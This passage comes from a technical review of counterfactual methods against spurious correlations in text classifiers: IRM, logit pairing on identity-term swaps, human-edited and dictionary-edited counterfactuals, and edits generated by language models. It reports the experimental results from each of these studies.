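| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM helped for three of the four groups, but the researchers estimated that a fully invariant model could have reached about 80%. The gain seemed to come from reduced reliance on the group. When they gave both models an explicit marker for comments about Black people, the ordinarily trained model's score fell by a further 9.4 points and the IRM model's by only 2.1. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers chose the training settings using the test environment, as was common in such studies at the time.

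To find out what IRM was relying on instead, they represented each comment by the sum of its word embeddings, and alternatively by their average. The two representations point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the number of words. After the reversal, IRM scored 62.3% with sums but only 50.0%, no better than chance, with averages. The stable feature it had found was most likely the length of the comment. Length predicted toxicity in all the environments because they came from the same collection, but it does not make a comment toxic, and Adragna and colleagues expected it to predict toxicity less well on Twitter, which limits the length of posts.

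## Swapping words while keeping the label

Training on pairs of texts, unlike the penalties based on signatures, directly targets the decision on each post, at least for the kinds of change in the pairs. The simplest way to make a pair is to replace one word with another and require the same output for both texts. Researchers developed this method mainly for identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". Such terms aren't a matter of style, but they are a good test of the method because they are easy to find and replace.

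*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. The word "gay" was relatively common in toxic training comments, and the classifier had learned the association. The goal is a classifier f with |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every copy x′ in which one identity term replaces another. This is counterfactual invariance limited to word swaps, with a small tolerance ε.

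### Hiding, copying and pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three ways to reach this goal. The crudest is blindness, which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before the text is classified. Both example sentences become "Some people are IDENTITY", so they get the same score. But the classifier can still score "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" differently, because "church" and "temple" still indicate the group.

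Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples with certain words swapped, and gives each copy the label of its original. If the training set contains "Some people are straight" with the label "non-toxic", augmentation adds "Some people are gay" with the same label. Training does not directly compare the model's scores for the two sentences.

Counterfactual logit pairing does compare them. A logit is the classifier's score before its conversion into a probability p, and equals ln(p/(1 − p)). With g(x) as the logit for text x, training minimises

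Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the usual prediction loss, x′ is a randomly chosen swapped copy of x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For the original classifier, the probabilities 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a probability of only 0.02 for the correct label, "non-toxic", so the prediction loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91. The penalty for pairing it with the sentence about straight people is 7.78λ, so the total is 11.70 when λ = 1. The table gives the same quantities for each method, calculated from the scores that Garg and colleagues report, with the prediction loss summed over both sentences.

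| Training method | Score for "gay" | Score for "straight" | Prediction loss | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.93 | 7.78 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 1.83 | 3.61 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 |

The blind classifier gave both sentences the same score, 0.61, and flagged both because the usual threshold is 0.5. Logit pairing passed both. It also gave 0.14 to "Some people are Christian", although "Christian" was not among the terms it trained on. The blind classifier gave that sentence 0.16, because the word was not hidden from it.

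### Results on toxic comments

Garg and colleagues trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or not, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They used 35 identity terms in training and kept others back for testing. The main measure was the average difference in predicted probability between a comment and its swapped copies. They computed it on short comments from a different forum, where identity terms were more common:

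| Training method | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Logit pairing on non-toxic texts only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

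Logit pairing almost eliminated the differences for terms used in training but reduced them by at most about a sixth for new terms. The classifier had mostly learned to ignore specific words rather than group membership in general.

Every method had an AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the Wikipedia test set. However, any loss of accuracy would mostly affect comments with identity terms, which are less common in that test set. Among the forum comments with these terms, the methods that reduced the differences passed more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. The effect on fairness between groups was also mixed. With λ = 5, the average gap in false positive rate between two identity terms fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the average gap in recall rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

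The classifier with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers read the 83 and judged that swapping the identity term could change the correct label in 27 of them. The other 56 suggest that the penalty also suppresses useful evidence in comments where the swap doesn't change the correct label.

The penalty was applied only to non-toxic comments because swaps are more likely to change the label of toxic ones. But the scores of toxic comments converged as well (last row of the table), because the classifier represents a word by the same list of numbers in every comment. Training with the penalty raised the average cosine similarity between the lists for different identity terms to above 0.8, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training (1 means that the lists point in the same direction). As a result, the classifier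 could no longer distinguish the terms well in any context.

In *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, a student project at Carleton College, Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues found a different order among the methods. They replaced the private forum data with Civil Comments, the collection from the IRM experiment. Augmentation worked better than in the original study and logit pairing worked worse. With a large λ, logit pairing brought the differences close to zero by classifying most comments as non-toxic.

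The source is modest, but it offers a plausible explanation for the better results with augmentation. The students added every possible swapped copy of each comment, while the original paper does not say how many it added. When the students added only one random copy, the benefit for the training terms shrank towards the original result. They attribute the heavier loss of recall to the change of test data. The ranking of the methods seems to depend on details of the set-up.

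### When a swap changes the label

All three methods assume that the swapped text should keep the original's label. Garg and colleagues give the counterexample of "That's so gay", which uses the group as an insult, and "That's so straight", which does not. They call such pairs asymmetric. Swapping words only in non-toxic comments doesn't guarantee that the label will still be right, because "black power" can become "white power".

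Stereotypes cause the same problem in less obvious ways. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" keeps the post hateful, but replacing it with "women" changes the label. To identify bad swaps, they use the language model GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each version, and keep a swapped version only if it is at least as probable as the original. The method deliberately uses the model's prejudices. GPT-2 has learned from human writing which stereotypes people apply to which groups, so it assigns a lower probability to a stereotype that names the wrong group.

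The researchers checked this on posts from the social network Gab. They selected 500 posts in which the original group was the most probable of 77 terms, hid the term and tried to guess it from four options. They were right 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the rest of the sentence often reveals the group. In a harder test, they chose the better of two swaps and agreed with GPT-2 on 63.07% of items, compared with 50% by chance.

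They then trained BERT with logit pairing on two hate speech datasets, one from Gab and the other from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Pairs used in training | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Logit difference on neutral sentences, Gab | Same, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 78.52 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
| All swaps in non-hateful posts | 70.02 | 77.62 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| Plausible swaps only | 73.31 | 81.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

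Choosing plausible swaps gave better accuracy and consistency than pairing only non-hateful posts. However, it did not preserve the distinctions that motivated it, since the average difference between swapped versions of stereotypical sentences also fell, from 2.22 to 0.75 for the classifier trained on Gab posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but by their own argument some of those swaps change the label. The effect of Garg and colleagues' penalty had similarly spread from non-toxic to toxic comments.

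*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence on how common bad swaps are. Crowdworkers judged whether pairs of comments deserved the same treatment from a moderator. For 97.5% of 240 word swaps between men and women, Christians and Muslims, or Black and white people, a majority of nine workers said yes. The figure was 78.8% in a later sample of 500 pairs, which included more groups, swaps between different kinds of group, and rewrites by language models. Workers often objected when a term like "boys" was replaced with a religious group. For example, "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" is a harmless question, but it sounds mocking when "boys" is changed to "Hindus".

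Dorner and colleagues trained a second classifier on such judgements to remove the bad pairs. It recognised only a minority of them at the usual threshold, and filtering brought no clear improvement, so some bad pairs seem tolerable. But when the researchers added 10,000 pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated non-toxic one, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments) fell to 71.1%. Filtering raised it again to 79.3%.

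### Learning the label instead of assuming it

A classifier could also learn from pairs whose label has changed, so discarding doubtful pairs wastes them. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps these pairs and predicts their labels. One of its examples changes "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great", which no longer expresses a favourable opinion.

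The procedure has four steps:

1. A text generator called Polyjuice edits existing sentences in eight ways, such as negating them, inserting words or changing quantifiers.
2. People label about 100 of the edited sentences.
3. A second classifier learns from these to predict the label of an edited sentence, given the edited version, the original and the original's label. In the better versions it also sees what the main classifier predicted for both sentences.
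4. The second classifier labels about 900 more edited sentences, and the main classifier trains on all 1,000.

The strongest version also directs the generator towards sentences with uncertain labels. The second classifier's task is easier than the main one's, because it is given the original label and only has to predict how an edit affected it.

The researchers tested the method on short film reviews and on pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing. For film reviews, they compared it with the usual assumption that an edit keeps the label, except that negation reverses it. The figures are error rates in per cent:

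| Test data | No edited sentences | Labels assumed | Labels learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that insert words | 17.54 | 7.72 | 2.01 |
| Edits that delete words | 20.99 | 7.83 | 1.75 |
| Edits that negate | 19.12 | 14.62 | 2.20 |
| Yelp reviews | 15.7 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| Amazon clothing reviews | 20.0 | 21.5 | 12.9 |

Assuming that edited sentences kept their original labels helped the classifier with edited sentences but made it slightly worse on reviews from other websites. Using predicted labels instead helped with both. The variety of edits still mattered. When Balashankar and colleagues left one type of edit out of all the training data, errors on that type rose to between 5% and 13%. They did not test toxicity, where people disagree more about the right label, or directly check the quality of the predicted labels.

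### Attributes that travel with the swapped word

A swap can also keep the label without fixing the underlying problem. *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2021) divides comments about identity groups into directed ones, which attack a person or group, and descriptive ones, which report something. The paper treats "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" as directed and toxic, and "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists" as descriptive and non-toxic, but Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, flagged both. The mix of directed and descriptive comments differs between groups, so a classifier that learns to ignore the group may also lose part of its ability to recognise an attack.

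The RDI method uses 130,721 sentences built from templates in which the group and the intent vary independently. Like logit pairing, it penalises differences in logits when only the group changes. It also rewards a difference in the right direction when a change of intent reverses the label. Combinations of group and intent that would otherwise be under-represented get more weight.

On Civil Comments, RDI raised AUROC by 0.52% overall and by 6.98% for comments about Black people, compared with ordinary training. The gains were statistically significant for comments about men, Jews, Muslims and Black people. RDI classified descriptive comments about every group better than logit pairing did, but it did worse on directed comments about women, LGBT people and disabled people. The results for directed and descriptive comments are approximate because another classifier, with 94.3% accuracy, sorted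 the comments into those two types.

### Finding the features to swap

These methods could address identity terms and intent only after someone suspected them. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates this step. GPT-4o reads batches of training comments without their labels and suggests surface patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment, such as a check for whether the comment contains "idiot" or "stupid". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code and sends back faulty lines for correction.

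For Civil Comments, GPT-4o made 1,695 suggestions, and 223 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed. Statistical tests then selected the patterns associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. The ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision went on to the next stage.

To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove it while keeping the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still fits. A pattern counts as used if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT but more extensive pretraining. The table shows how far the probability of "toxic" fell, in percentage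 points:

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | 46.3 | 45.2 |
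| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

These numbers are upper limits. When a comment contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the effect measured for each pattern includes the effects of the others. When it removed interjections alone, the effect on BERT was not statistically significant.

The largest effect is the hardest to interpret, because calling someone an idiot is a good part of what makes a comment toxic under a definition that includes rudeness. A classifier that responds to the word may therefore be classifying correctly. Testing the classifier can't settle whether an insult counts as a shortcut, since that depends on how toxicity is defined. The rewrites were supposed to keep the label, and a human reviewer agreed that 49 of 50 did, but that sample contained only five rewrites per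 pattern.

The patterns still helped repair the classifier. *UNMASK* used them to build balanced groups of comments, then retrained only the last layer of BERT. Accuracy in the worst-performing combination of label and identity group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used identity labels from human annotators had reached 70.1% in the worst-performing group.

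### From identity terms to style

Logit pairing works with any pair of texts, so in principle it applies to style without modification. Blindness does not, because there is rarely a single word to hide. A dialect, for example, involves grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. This also makes style hard to recognise with a line of code, which *UNMASK* needs to detect a shortcut, so it lists style bias among the shortcuts it cannot detect. Frequent use of "you" and interjections are about as close to style as its list for Civil Comments comes.

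Even references to identity groups often involve more than one word, so *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) gives a language model a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". People check the result. The paper uses the pairs of original and rewritten comments to find harmless comments that a classifier wrongly flags.

Dorner and colleagues provide the best evidence on how far training on word swaps carries over to freer rewrites. Besides swapping words from lists, they trained a program to remove the parts of a comment that revealed a group and fill the gaps with text about another group. They then trained RoBERTa on Civil Comments with logit pairing and measured how often it gave both halves of a pair the same label:

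| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Agreement on swaps of 50 terms | Agreement on freer rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| Swaps of 50 terms | 87.0% | 98.3% | 86.3% |
| Freer rewrites | 85.9% | 95.3% | 95.4% |

Training on word swaps improved results on rewrites about half as much as training on rewrites did. On word swaps, training on rewrites worked nearly as well as training on the swaps themselves. However, training on the freer rewrites lowered balanced accuracy by an additional 1.1 points. The majority of the crowdworkers also judged that word swaps preserved the rest of the content in every case, while freer rewrites did so in only 91.2%.

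## Minimal edits that change the label

Most of the pairs in the last section keep the label and change something irrelevant to it. Label-flipping edits instead change the content and leave tone, dialect and other aspects of style alone. They appeal to people worried about style because an editor doesn't have to imitate a dialect, or even know which stylistic features the classifier relies on.

### Why style should stop predicting the label

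In the earlier example of 200 posts, 80 of the 100 posts with swearing are toxic, as are 20 of the 100 polite ones. If an editor writes a second version of each post, with the opposite label but the same style, the 80 toxic posts with swearing gain 80 harmless counterparts that still contain swearing, and the 20 harmless ones gain 20 toxic counterparts. The enlarged training set has 100 toxic and 100 harmless posts with swearing, and the same numbers of polite ones. Swearing no longer predicts the label, and neither does any other feature the editor left unchanged, including features nobody noticed.

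The argument assumes that the editor leaves the swearing in, but the quickest way to make a hostile post harmless is often to delete the swear word. If the editor does this to half of the 80 toxic posts with swearing, the enlarged set has 100 toxic and 60 harmless posts with swearing. That makes 62.5% of the posts with swearing toxic, compared with 41.7% of the polite posts. The association between swearing and toxicity is weaker than before, but a classifier can still learn it.

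### Edits by hand

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit about 2,500 film reviews from IMDb. Each worker had to reverse the review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. The researchers rejected about 2% of the edited versions as failures, then kept one version of each review at random. Workers spent roughly five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it.

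Workers changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic" and a rating of 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. Some added scare quotes and "who are they kidding?" to suggest sarcasm. These additions changed the tone along with the opinion, so the human edits did not hold style entirely constant. The two workers who edited each review seldom changed the same words. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest.

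The researchers then trained several classifiers on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of them: a support vector machine (SVM), which adds up a weight for each word; a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network; and BERT.

| Classifier | Training reviews | IMDb | Edited IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
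| SVM | Original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| | Half edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | Original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| | Half edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT | Original | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| | Half edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The large gains on edited reviews are weaker evidence, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits left detectable patterns. The last three columns, which show results on three outside sources, are better evidence. Training on edited reviews gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five classifiers, with the number of training reviews held equal.

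The SVM's weights show where the gain came from. Trained on the original reviews, it treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so the associations were reversed in the edited reviews. In the combined set they cancelled out, and the words stopped being predictive. Genre is part of a review's topic rather than its style, but it stayed constant within each pair, as style is supposed to. To measure how much the unedited text reveals about the label, another test deleted the edited passages from the SVM's training reviews. The SVM still classified 57.8% of ordinary reviews correctly, although the remaining words were compatible with either label.

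Kaushik and his co-authors also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset like MNLI. In SNLI, the first sentence of each pair (the premise) describes a scene. Workers changed either the premise or the second sentence (the hypothesis) to produce each of the two other labels. BERT scored 67.1% on edited pairs after training on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, and 55.4% after training on 8,300 original pairs. On ordinary SNLI pairs, training mostly on edited pairs gave the lower score, 73.5% against 77.8%. The researchers did not test these classifiers on inference data from another source.

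### Edits by dictionary

A year later, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the editors with a dictionary of antonyms. Their running example is a negative book review, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". A logistic regression had learned that "free" is a bad sign, because the word was common in negative reviews of Kindle books. The method runs as follows:

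1. Train a classifier and list the words with the largest weights, such as "free" and "boring".
2. For each text containing a listed word, remove the word and look for the most similar text with the opposite label, from which another listed word has also been removed. A close match suggests that the word decides the label.
3. Keep a word if its best match has a similarity above 0.95.
4. Look up antonyms, and accept only those whose weights have the opposite sign.
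5. Replace every kept word in the training texts with an antonym, reverse the labels, and train on the old and new texts together.

The example becomes "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me", with a positive label. Each such copy makes the frequency of "free" more equal across the two classes.

The third step kept 32 words for film reviews, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them determine sentiment. The table gives each training set's percentage accuracy on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment.

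| Edits added to the training data | Film reviews: ordinary | Edited | Kindle sentences: ordinary | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Antonyms of automatically chosen words | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Antonyms of words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Edits by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

The dictionary of fewer than 300 words chosen by people came within about a point of human editing on edited film reviews, though it reduced accuracy more on ordinary ones. Performance levelled off after about 100 words. The spurious weight of "movie" shrank from −0.236 to 0.028, but that of "free" only from −1.41 to −0.919, presumably because many negative texts with "free" contained no word that the method could replace. Wang and Culotta found that the classifiers became more sensitive to sentiment words, but did not test whether they generalise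 better to other websites.

### A linear model of complete and incomplete edits

Swapping words for their antonyms can reverse the label of only some reviews, and the people who edited reviews by hand rarely agreed on what to change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a simple model to work out what happens when edits change only part of the content.

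The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each text is a list of numbers x = (x_r, x_s). The robust features x_r relate to the label in the same way everywhere. The spurious features x_s, which could be stylistic, may relate to it differently in new data. Given the label, both follow normal distributions:

x_r ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I) and x_s ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I)

So a positive label shifts the robust features by μ_r and the spurious ones by μ_s, and a negative label shifts them the other way. (The label comes first, so the model is anti-causal.) The classifier is a weighted sum w·x fitted by least squares, whose solution is w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y). In the original data both kinds of feature vary with the label, so both receive weight. The robust classifier is the one that uses only x_r:

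w_inv = (Σ_r⁻¹μ_r, 0), where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of x_r.

An edit adds a vector z = (yz_r, yz_s) to the text and changes the label from y to −y. The best edit leaves the spurious features unchanged, so z_s = 0. The z_r that makes the new label most probable is −2μ_r, which moves the robust features from the centre of one class, yμ_r, to the centre of the other, −yμ_r.

After complete edits, the spurious features have the same average under both labels, so their covariance with y is zero. Their covariance with the robust features is also zero, because the two vary together in the original texts and in opposite directions in the edited ones. Least squares therefore gives x_s zero weight and recovers the robust classifier w_inv exactly, without anyone having to identify the spurious features.

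Editors change some of the robust features, x_r1, and leave the others, x_r2, alone. In the training data, x_r2 keeps its value while the label changes, just as a spurious feature does, so the classifier learns to ignore it. In an example from the paper, the premise mentions two children eating a pizza. One edit changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, and another changes "two" to "three". A classifier that sees only edits of the first kind learns to predict the label from verbs and ignore numbers.

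Whether this is worse than no augmentation depends on how much of the content the editors cover. Let all variances be 1 and let μ_r and μ_s have length 1. Then m = ‖μ_r1‖², the squared length of the edited part, is the share of the squared signal that the edited features carry. The three classifiers have these weights:

- robust: (μ_r/2, 0)
- no augmentation: (μ_r/3, μ_s/3)
- incomplete edits: μ_r1/(1 + m) on the edited features and zero on everything else.

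Joshi and He define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and the robust classifier's, on test data in which the spurious features have become pure noise. Without augmentation the error is 1/6, or about 0.167. For incomplete edits they derive an error of 1/2 + m/(1 + m) − m, where m is the share of the signal that the edits cover. This exceeds 1/6 when m is below (1 + √13)/6, so augmentation would hurt unless the edits covered more than about 77% of the signal. At m = 0.6 the error is 0.275, worse than without augmentation, and at m = 0.8 it is 0.144, slightly better.

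However, this threshold is too high, because one term in the derivation omits the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which both follow the label. Including that correlation gives an error of (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) and a break-even point of m = 0.5. Accuracy, based on the sign of the output, has the same break-even point, since it is Φ(√m) for incomplete edits and Φ(1/√2) without augmentation, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

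| Share of signal edited, m | Error, published formula | Error, corrected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.386 | 0.214 | 73.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 78.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.056 | 81.4% |
| 1 (complete edits) | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| No augmentation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |

The correction changes the conclusion at 0.6 but not the main point, since edits that cover less than half of the signal still do harm. The break-even point also depends on how the spurious features change. If their association with the label reverses at full strength instead of becoming noise, the two halves of the unaugmented classifier cancel and it is right only 50% of the time, so any edits would help.

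### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

To look for the same effect in real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 versions with a single type of edit, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column of the table is a test set containing one type of edit and the corresponding original pairs. The figures are accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

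| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The augmented classifiers did worse than the unaugmented one in 11 of the 15 cases where the test used a different type of edit from the training set. The largest loss came from training on insertions and testing on negation, where the augmented classifier scored 55.0% and the unaugmented one 69.3%. That test set has only 80 items, so the gap is about 11 items, and it narrowed to nine points when the researchers repeated the experiment with different samples. The gap disappeared when they trained on 7,000 pairs, of which only a tenth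 were edits, and both classifiers scored 77.25%. A large supply of ordinary examples apparently keeps the classifier using the features that the editors did not change.

Results were better for question answering. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, edited examples replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples. Augmentation helped in 10 of 12 comparisons across edit types. For instance, training on word replacements raised accuracy on questions with changed quantifiers from 61.0% to 70.8%. The two losses, of 2.6 and 2.2 points, came from training on negation.

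Variety mattered more than quantity in these experiments. With the total held at 1,400 SNLI pairs, each additional type of edit tended to raise accuracy on MNLI, which draws on other kinds of text. Adding more edits from the same collection helped much less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, adding ordinary SNLI pairs worked better. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) also found an advantage for diverse edits in detecting sexism and hate speech.

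One response is to drop the requirement that edits be minimal, as *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) does to get richer training data. The drawback for style is that the more an editor rewrites, the more likely the tone is to change.

### Why reviews and inference gave different answers

The best-known negative result, which predates this analysis, comes from Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 inference pairs from the Mechanical Turk project and tested it on MNLI. The model did better than one trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. If editing a pair takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits instead of new pairs.

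The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement with the earlier results. Edits look useful when added to existing data but useless when they replace new data. An edited review repeats most of its original, so the edited set contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. But size cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Kaushik and colleagues also held the number of reviews equal, and classifiers trained on edited reviews still did better on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

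The linear model helps explain how the tasks differ. Sentiment depends largely on evaluative words, and an antonym list of fewer than 300 words did almost as well as human editors on the edited film reviews. Edits of reviews therefore probably cover much of the relevant content. In inference, almost any word can decide the label, including a verb, a number or a place, so 8,300 pairs can cover only a small part of the possibilities.

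The spurious cues also differ. In film reviews they were words like "horror", which editors left alone. In SNLI, as in MNLI, negation is a spurious cue for contradiction, and inserting "not" is also an easy way to turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction. The editors therefore strengthened the cue they were supposed to neutralise, and the share of hypotheses with a negation word that were contradictions was higher in the edited data than in the original. Huang and colleagues found that training on the edits lowered accuracy on hypotheses with "and false is not true" added to the end, which leaves their meaning unchanged. In Joshi and He's version of this test, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

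In moderation, swearing is closer to negation than to "horror", because editors are tempted to delete it.

The effect of the edits also depends on the classifier. On MNLI, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining may already let it learn from ordinary examples what it was meant to learn from the edits.

### Edits by language models

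Language models have made edits inexpensive to produce, but many of their edits do not change the correct label, a problem the human editors mostly avoided. Labeling these edits as if they did puts wrong labels in the training set. In the extreme case, the language model returns the text unchanged, and the classifier is trained on the same text with two opposite labels.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three language models edit texts in six languages. The models picked the words that most affected the label and replaced them. The researchers then trained a multilingual version of BERT on the original and edited texts in all six languages. They used two datasets, XNLI (a translated version of MNLI) and SIB200 (sentences sorted into seven topics). The table gives the percentage accuracy after training without edits, then the range after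 training with edits from each of the three models.

| Language | XNLI: no edits | With edits | SIB200: no edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | 73.5–74.6 | 82.8 | 83.8–86.9 |
| Spanish | 68.7 | 69.9–71.3 | 87.9 | 88.9–89.9 |
| German | 67.6 | 68.3–68.7 | 87.9 | 84.9–87.9 |
| Arabic | 63.2 | 64.8–65.1 | 54.6 | 49.5–56.6 |
| Hindi | 62.0 | 61.1–62.5 | 80.8 | 75.8–83.8 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | 55.2–57.7 | 78.8 | 70.7–76.8 |

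Edits helped in English and Spanish every time and hurt in Swahili every time. Differences of a point or two on SIB200 mean little, because a single test sentence can change the score by about a point. When the researchers trained on English texts alone, English edits improved inference in English but usually lowered accuracy in the other languages, by as much as 5.1 points in Arabic.

Researchers normally count an edit as successful if it changes a classifier's prediction, and 87% to 92% of the English edits on SIB200 did. But Wang and colleagues report that such edits often left the true topic unchanged, and they blame the resulting wrong labels for some of the losses.

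The researchers filtered out edits that copied the original or were in the wrong language, both of which a program can detect. This raised inference accuracy slightly, by 0.2 points in English, 0.4 in Arabic, 0.7 in German and 1.2 in Spanish. They also report inference gains of 2.3 points for Hindi and 2.2 for Swahili, but the starting scores for those two languages match the topic task, so these may be topic results. The filter could not catch subtler failures, such as an added "not" that doesn't change the label or an added clause that contradicts the rest of the sentence. Predicting the label of each edit, as Balashankar and colleagues did for film reviews, would address these failures more directly.

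Repeated attempts can also improve the edits. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a method in which a language model edits a text until a classifier predicts the target label. After each failed attempt, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that influenced it most. The paper compares iFlip with three older methods. CGG gives the language model the words that most influence the classifier, FIZLE only prompts it for a minimal edit, and Causal What-Ifs has it revise its own edits without outside feedback. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after training on the edits, all generated by the small model OLMo2-7B. AG News is a set of news articles sorted into four topics.

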